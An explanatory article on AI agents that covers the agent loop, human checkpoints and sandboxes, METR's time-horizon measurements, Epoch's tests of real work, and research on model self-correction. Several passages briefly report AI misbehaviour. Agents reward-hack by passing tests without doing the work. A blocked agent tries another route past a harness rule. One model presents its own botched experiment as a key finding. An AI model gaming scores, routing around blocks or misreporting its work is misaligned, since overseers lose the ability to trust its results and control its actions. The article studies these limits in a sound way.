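# AI systems that work with less human intervention: long tasks, self-correction and the human checks that remain

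## How an AI agent works and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works towards a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out with software tools and reading the results. It repeats these steps until it judges that it has reached the goal or something stops it. Companies now sell agents that write and run code, manage files and do office work across several applications. Their developers want agents to take on longer tasks, find and fix their own mistakes, and turn to a person less often. Which decisions a person still makes depends on what the agent is able and allowed to do alone.

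### One bug, with a chatbot and with an agent

Suppose the login page of a website has a bug. A programmer pastes the faulty code into a chatbot and gets back a suggested correction. She copies that into the file, runs the program, sees a new error and pastes the error back. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says chat assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself". Nothing on her computer changes unless she changes it, so she checks every step, even without intending to, but she is also the slowest part of the process.

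An AI agent can take actions such as changing a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. Each time the model runs, it produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as an instruction to run a command. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the command, adds the output to the model's input, and runs the model again. When the model writes an answer with no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

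The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates this loop with a small repair. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code works correctly.) On the first pass, the model requests a run of the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the file and the tests. On the third, it edits the file and requests the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence. The user's only part is to type the one-line request and read the one-line report. In a sample printout on the same page, a test-fixing run costs about three cents.

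The tests gave the model feedback it could use to correct its code, as the programmer had done by pasting errors back into the chatbot. This check is automatic but limited, since code can pass every test and still be wrong in a way that no test covers.

The loop has no fixed length. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. A vague request such as "improve this codebase" can keep an agent running for a long time, so Anthropic lets developers cap the number of passes and the money spent. A cap of two passes would have stopped the repair above before the agent made the edit.

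### Six stages at which a person can decide

The programmer no longer carries out the steps, but she can still decide at six stages of the task.

1. **Setting the goal.** She asks for the failing tests in one file to pass. Had she asked for "a better login page", the agent would have had to settle many more questions for itself.
2. **Approving the plan.** Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the model reads the code and proposes what it will do without editing it. She can change the proposal, accept it or drop it.
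3. **Approving each action.** The harness shows a permission prompt, a request that she approve one particular action before the agent takes it. In the manual mode that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes, the agent asks before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The small repair would therefore produce three prompts, one for the edit and one for each run of the tests.
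4. **Answering or interrupting during the run.** The agent may stop to ask her something. She may also step in unasked: the Escape key cancels the running tool call, while a typed correction waits until the current calls finish.
5. **Accepting the result.** She reads the changed lines and decides whether they are right. Teams often do this through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main version of the code.
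6. **Releasing it into use.** Someone merges the change and puts the new login page in front of real customers.

A stage is a human checkpoint only if the task cannot continue, or its result cannot take effect, until a person decides. The Escape key is not a checkpoint, because the agent continues if nobody presses it. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review with a similar list of positions, argues against treating "human in the loop" as a safeguard that a system either has or lacks. It points out that a person who approves a plan sees different information and has a different workload from one who inspects the finished work.

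People can also hand a stage to another model. GitHub, the code-hosting company, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that its AI reviewer's approval can count towards the approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose which files it covers. Merging is a separate step. For pull requests that its cloud agent writes, GitHub requires a person to review and merge, and bars the person who requested the work from approving it. A project's rules can therefore require approval without requiring it from a person, so one has to check whether a person or a model is giving it.

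### What oversight can prevent

Most of the differences between forms of oversight depend on whether someone can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information in the model's context and the world outside. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point. Actions in the outside world may change nothing, have effects that a later step can exactly reverse, or be irreversible, meaning that no remedy exists or that it costs too much. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. For example, a manager's approval does not make a bank transfer any easier to reverse.

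Even in a small coding job, how easily a programmer can reverse a change to a file can depend on which tool the model used to make it. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before its editing tool changes it, so the programmer can go back. But Anthropic warns that this undo function does not cover files changed by a shell command or most edits by subagents (further copies of the model that take on part of the work). It also does not cover databases or other remote systems.

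Only approval before an action lets a person judge a particular act before it happens, so it is the natural choice for payments and deletions. It works only if the person understands the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that someone asked "allow this action?" cannot see what authority they are giving the agent. According to the same paper, too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically, too few may arrive after an irreversible step, and nobody has yet worked out the right number. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that people review requests less well when they are frequent or hurried. Approving a whole plan spares the user most of the prompts, but agents often run into things the plan did not cover, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges. Claude Code now starts by default in a mode where a classifier, not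 the user, vets most actions.

In escalation, the agent works alone until a set condition is met, then hands the decision to a person. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation that uses agents to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The design included a checkpoint where an expert would confirm every dispatch. As the sorting grew more accurate, the designers left that checkpoint out and sent the expert only the items on which the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. This saves a great deal of labour, but it cannot catch mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, although here the person who receives a misdirected email can notice the error. Conditions that the harness can test for itself, such as mounting costs or an attempt to delete something, do not have this weakness, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

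Monitoring means watching an agent's actions or written reasoning without approving each step. It can help a person stop a mistake that unfolds over an hour, but it does little about one that takes a second. If an agent has already emptied a database, stopping it only prevents what it would have done next. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents may interact with one another and work at a speed and scale that people can't supervise, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail once an action is irreversible.

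A person who reviews an agent's work after the run can take her time, run her own tests and read the finished change as a whole. If release requires her approval, she can also keep a bad result out of use. But she can't prevent what the agent has already done to the outside world. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action. She can seldom repair the damage either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to undo outside effects, such as a payment already made, was rarer than any other kind of rollback. Logs can help explain an incident but can't reverse it. OpenAI (2026), for example, uses Codex's logs to reconstruct what a user asked for and what the agent then did.

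Review has more force when the agent writes a draft and the real record changes only when someone commits it. Safin and Balta call this write staging. If the draft is wrong, the reviewer throws it away. A pull request does this for code, holding back a change that might otherwise have gone straight to customers.

The last form of intervention is a limit set in advance, the only form that doesn't need anyone present. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, a closed computing environment that determines what Codex can technically reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only in the folder it is working in. Within that folder, it cannot alter the directory where Git, the usual version-control program, keeps the project's history, which protects the programmer's ability to restore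 earlier versions.

Limits of this kind hold at any speed, whether or not the model follows its instructions. An instruction in the user's request is much weaker. When a long run fills the space that the model can read, the harness replaces older text with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. "Don't touch the customer database" could be lost this way, but a limit set by withholding the database password would remain in place.

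Limits on what an agent can do still leave gaps. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the commands that Codex itself runs, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own restrictions. When Claude Code's harness blocks a tool call, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a rule that blocks one route may leave another open. A sandbox also cannot detect bad decisions about actions it permits. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit auth.ts for its task could write code that lets strangers log in.

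None of these forms replaces the others, and it is sensible to match them to the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps, such as moving around a website, and checking them later, but requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. It also recommends that agents use drafts and trial runs wherever a task allows, so that fewer actions need a person's approval.

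### Capability, running time and permission

Someone who says an AI agent can work on its own for eight hours could mean that it can finish a task that would take a skilled person eight hours (capability), that it runs for eight hours before anyone checks on it (running time), or that its owners allow it to act for that long without asking them (permission). Each of these can be high while the others are low.

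METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures capability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent a fraction of that time. Easy work can also keep an agent running almost indefinitely. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that spent a week on them would have shown no more capability than the first problem required.

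*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the level of autonomy as something operators configure in the harness for each task or tool, rather than a fixed property of the agent. Safin and Balta distinguish autonomy (how much the system does without a person) from agency (what it can see and affect). In their example, one agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries without approval, but cannot alter official records. Another can update records and send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step. Codex also separates the two, so a user can switch off every approval prompt and still confine the agent to reading files.

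How much permission an agent should have depends partly on how capable its model is. Safin and Balta argue that when people have fewer chances to correct errors, an agent works reliably only if its permissions stay within what the model can handle alone, and a stronger model can handle more. But one of the time-horizon measurement's main authors stresses in a note published by METR (2026) that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. When errors are serious and hard to spot, a model may need a success rate of 98% or more before it makes sense to delegate the work.

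### Why developers want all three to grow

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* says of agents that independent operation "is exactly what makes them valuable". The three-cent repair shows the commercial reason. At fifty dollars an hour, one minute of a programmer's attention costs more than 25 such runs, so answering three permission prompts can easily cost more than the work being approved. Prompts also delay the work, since an agent that asks for permission at six in the evening may sit idle until morning.

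The larger gain comes from running agents in parallel. Claude Code users can run several sessions at once in separate copies of a project, and an agent can pass pieces of its task to subagents. One person can perhaps answer questions from two or three agents, but hardly from fifty. An agent's capability determines how large a task that person can hand over, its running time determines how many tasks can be under way at once, and its permissions determine whether it finishes a task or gets stuck at the first thing it isn't allowed to touch. Raising only one of these gains little; for example, an agent that runs all night on a task beyond its ability just produces more faulty work.

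Safin and Balta observe that the weakest step in a chain limits the whole, so speeding up any other step may not increase total output. Once agents write code in minutes, the slow step is a person reading it, which adds pressure to automate the later decision to accept the result.

The number of human interventions alone doesn't measure how much labour this saves. According to the METR note, an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each remaining intervention will take more work.

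## How long a task AI can finish alone: METR's measurements

A company can read an agent's running time from a log and its permissions from a settings file, but measuring its capability requires an experiment. That experiment needs a unit that fits both a one-line repair and a month of engineering. METR's time horizon uses the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

### Timing people, then agents

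*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.) For some tasks METR has no reliable timing and uses an expert's estimate, or the time someone took while testing the task.

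The tasks come mainly from three collections, according to *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. RE-Bench contains research engineering tasks in machine learning, HCAST contains a broader range of hard software tasks, and SWAA contains small tasks that involve operating a computer. Each task is self-contained and has a success criterion that software can test.

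METR first tries out a new model on a small practice set to choose a harness and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the model six independent times on every task in the main set, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Earlier measurements used around eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI. Some agents get a passing score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the score. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

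METR now has around a thousand passes and failures, each with a human time beside it. To these it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and *β* to the agent's record. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from ten minutes to twenty counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half for any *β*.

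For a hypothetical agent with a horizon of 120 minutes and a *β* of 1, the formula simplifies to 120 / (120 + *t*). The agent's probability of success is 120/150, or 80%, on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. So its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

One could also read off a 98% horizon, which for this agent is about two and a half minutes, but METR doesn't publish figures for such high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of method and on faulty tasks. If one task in fifty is broken, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

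### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They attributed the growth mainly to improvements in reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They wrote that if the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI would automate many tasks that take a person a month within five years.

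By January 2026 the suite had few hard tasks left. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but the trend was steeper. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one. The two figures were based on slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the steeper trend to its new estimates for models it had already measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the change in tasks and random variation between runs.

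The choice of starting year matters even more. METR still got a doubling time of 196 days when it counted from 2019, using the old figures for the earliest models, but it got 89 days when it counted only from 2024. A doubling time quoted without a starting year is therefore ambiguous by more than a factor of two.

The table shows how the horizons grew. The first five rows come from METR's January revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher.

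| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
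| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

In mid-January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. About seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". But she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the upper end of its interval is more than twelve times the lower end.

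The interval is so wide because the agent fails too few of the suite's tasks for METR to locate the 50% point on the curve precisely. When an agent passes nearly every task, horizons of ten and fifty hours fit its results almost equally well. METR also knows least about the length of the few tasks that remain hard. It had human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

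METR has since made its task suite harder. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

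A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's figures of 131 and 89, so the November update continues the recent trend and doesn't show a new acceleration. Going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours would take just under three doublings, or ten to eleven months at this pace.

Over a year, though, doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten, while the original trend of doubling every seven months multiplies it by a little over three. If the faster pace continued, agents would reach tasks of a working month around mid-2027, well before the 2030 that Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation allowed for.

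### How solid the numbers are

The trend is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to test how much the results depend on the human completion times, which METR's curve treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times suggest. If everyone METR timed was unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours.

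Measuring the trend on a logarithmic scale explains much of this contrast. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the number of months between doublings stays the same. Only an error whose factor varies with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger experts may have attempted the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but outsiders can't test this without more data from METR.

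METR thinks the people it times probably take longer than professionals who do equivalent work every day, because they start each task without prior context. That would make the horizons too long for comparing an agent with an experienced employee, which is the opposite of the error from the failed attempts.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. It found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Outside that range, the straight line fits fairly well. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

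This matters most for the older part of the trend. Some of the rapid growth when models' horizons were a few minutes long may have come from crossing the flat stretch. The flat stretch can't explain the growth from five hours to a working week, because it ends long before five hours. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as new suites add longer tasks.

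### What someone who delegates can infer

A manager who hears that an agent has a horizon of a working week may wonder whether to hand it a week's work. The agent will probably finish sooner than a person would, but the manager will care more about whether it succeeds.

A 50% horizon could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it can do half of them and never the other half. METR says the truth lies in between, and gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. On the remaining third, the outcome varied from run to run. (METR then put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The January revision raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes.)

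Running the agent again would therefore have helped with only a third of the tasks. A manager who knew beforehand which tasks the agent could always do could delegate those and keep the rest, but the horizon is an average over the suite and doesn't identify them. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if software can detect its failures, because the manager then steps in only for those. Without such a check, someone has to examine every result, which on a hard task may take nearly as much effort as doing the work.

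The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out "quite a gap" between the 50% and 80% horizons. With the invented agent's slope, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would become ten hours at 80% and only 49 minutes at 98%. One of the measurement's main authors suggests the 98% rate for work where errors are serious and hidden. These figures are only illustrations, since slopes differ between agents, but they show why a horizon of "a week" is a poor guide to what one can leave an agent to do unsupervised.

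METR finds that time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates follow very similar trends, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, AI systems will eventually be reliable at tasks they now complete only some of the time. In the example, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about seven months at the current pace, and the 98% horizon is about 20 months behind.

The kind of work matters as much as the success rate. A two-hour task in METR's suite is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours from a written description. Most paid work depends on earlier conversations, office habits and knowledge of a particular code base, and software can't score it. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A program can also pass its tests and still need an afternoon of cleanup before a team would accept it. In later work, METR found that performance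 drops substantially when results are judged on overall quality as well as on passing the automatic check.

METR has also measured horizons outside software, which grow exponentially too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent might be able to do a week of programming but only a few minutes of some other kind of office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what agents do at those companies.

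### Tests of judgment

METR's November update included judgment tasks from AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task has no answer key, but METR's staff are well placed to judge because METR designs such evaluations itself. A good design has to measure something worth knowing, resist reward hacking and be practical to run. METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

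That result is striking for systems that can do a week of programming, but it is coarse, because a count of useful designs doesn't distinguish a near miss from a worthless proposal. METR's researchers also know which evaluations they already have and which they have tried and dropped. A model without this knowledge could easily propose something sensible that METR had no use for.

In the other task Newsroom America describes, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person can assess an argument in far less than a working week, so the length of the task is unlikely to explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that judging arguments takes a skill that writing code does not train. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding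 needs much more work.

Epoch AI tested models on work closer to an ordinary job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. For each task, the researchers wrote a rubric listing the requirements they would expect a human colleague's work to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could let AI do the task.

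In October 2026 the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it, so the score is not a measure of how much of the work AI could do. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

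The errors show why someone still had to check the work. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their text so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran to the end and produced figures, so it would have passed a check that covered only whether the program had finished. To catch the mistake, a reader who knew the subject would have to ask why so many answers were missing.

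When the researchers asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

Newer models did not change the overall conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

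No model passes Epoch's test, partly because of how Epoch maintains it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic task, making a chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch drops each task as soon as a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for models. The average score could then stay stable even as people keep handing tasks over to machines. The list of tasks that Epoch has handed over is therefore at least as informative as the score on those it has kept.

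### Why feedback may be the limit

Agents have advanced fastest on tasks with quick and clear feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that scores well. If the task is to write a program, a developer can run tests to score each attempt within seconds, and can repeat this a great many times. A research direction may take months to evaluate, and even then experts may disagree about whether it was a good one, so training on such choices gives far fewer and less reliable scores.

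Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this explanation. It found faster progress on three measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which was tested without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a change.

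METR's main result comes from its original suite of tasks, all of which had automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The horizon may therefore have grown fastest on the kind of task that METR found easiest to measure.

Feedback also matters while an agent is working. The agent in the first section could see from the failing tests in auth.ts that its job was not finished. An agent that plans a study gets no such signal when the plan is poor, and each later step builds on the earlier ones. This is one reason errors limit the length of tasks an agent can finish. Quick feedback can break a week of work into hundreds of small problems, each with its own check, while an agent without it may not discover a mistake made on Monday until the end of the week.

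AI companies have focused on programming and mathematics, so the progress there could reflect effort and money as well as the ease of checking. Missing context must also contribute, since employees know much that nobody has written down. But it can't be the only cause, because Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the style Epoch wanted and still crowded its graphic. To separate these causes, someone would have to give models the same background as an employee and compare tasks that differ only in how quickly the result can be checked.

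AI can also improve at tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. Whether a chart is good enough to publish is partly a matter of taste, but Fable 5.1 now usually makes acceptable basic charts, and Epoch has partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

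## Can a model correct its own mistakes? From prompting to training

Quick feedback helps an agent only if the model can use it to fix its work. An agent may take thousands of steps in a long run, and it can't be left alone if a person has to find each mistake. Developers therefore want self-correction, in which a model finds and fixes its own errors without a person pointing them out. Early experiments suggested that language models were bad at this, but training has since made them better.

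### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that a single unrepaired error ruins the whole task. If errors are independent of one another, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a ten-step task about nine times in ten, but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. Its chance of success falls to 50% at ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, where *p* is its accuracy per step. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks. A rise from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

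Self-correction can let an agent complete longer tasks without making its first tries any better. If an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong but repairs nine errors in ten before it goes on, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The agent then has an even chance of completing 693 steps without a lasting error, instead of 69.

But checking can also do damage, because a model may "repair" something that was right. Let *c* be the share of errors that the agent repairs and *b* the share of correct steps that it spoils. The probability that a step ends up wrong is

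$$q = (1-p)(1-c) + p\,b$$

With *p* at 99%, *c* at 90% and *b* at zero, *q* is 0.1%, as above. If the agent also spoils one correct step in a hundred, *q* rises to 1.09% and the odds of success are even at 63 steps, which is worse than not checking at all.

### Ord's half-life and its withdrawal

In 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He measured length in minutes of human work instead of steps, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, which Ord compared to the half-life of a radioactive substance:

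$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the model, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

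Ord's curve fitted the data about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better, possibly because they go back and fix the parts they got wrong. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. However, the human data pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

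By February 2026, Ord no longer assumed a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses a newer analysis of METR's data, which let the failure rate change with task length and found that it fell for every model. The analysis's shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant rate and lower for a falling one, was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, so the agent above could do six hours of work at 80% reliability rather than 13. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the new analysis but gives 99% horizons 20 times as long, so Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

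*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's success curves cannot show that agents recover from mistakes as they work, even when the failure rate falls. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. Average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The chance of getting through the next hour appears to rise from 70% to 76% and then 81%, although no agent has improved, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes. To learn whether models correct themselves, researchers have to observe their attempts directly.

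### Prompting a model to check its own answer

The first attempts changed only the prompts and left the model itself unchanged. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and use the criticism to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and the rewriting helped a great deal on most of them. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won about three quarters of comparisons with its first drafts. On a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45.

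Mathematics was the exception: GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve. When ChatGPT reviewed its own answers, its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, had an agent that failed a task write a note about what had gone wrong and try again with the note in its memory. One test was ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as chilling a tomato. Under a simple rule, the agent stopped to reflect if it had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. With the notes, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over a dozen trials, while an agent that retried without notes stopped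 improving after six or seven trials. The method also scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems on which GPT-4 had scored 80%. For these problems, the agent wrote its own tests, ran them, and used the results to revise its programs.

These results encouraged the idea that a model can correct its mistakes simply by rechecking its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined where the gains came from. In some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on question answering, software had compared each answer with the correct one and let the model retry only when the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without this help on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

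| Model and test | First answer | Retrying only when wrong | Two rounds of checking with no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the signal, every score in the table fell. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, dropped from 62% to 36.5% on the mathematics problems. Rewording the request to check did not prevent the drop for GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2.

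Huang and colleagues also found that one of Self-Refine's largest gains, on writing sentences that include given concepts, came partly from an incomplete original prompt. The request for criticism had explained the task more fully. When the first prompt contained the full instructions, first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. On GSM8K, a debate among several copies of a model reached 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

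### What feedback from outside adds

A loop that stops once the answer is right cannot change a right answer to a wrong one, so *b* in the formula above is zero. Without that protection, the more accurate a model already is, the more its self-correction depends on leaving right answers unchanged. On GSM8K, 95.5% of GPT-4's answers were already right. Even if it had corrected all of the other 4.5%, changing one right answer in twenty to a wrong one would have lowered its score.

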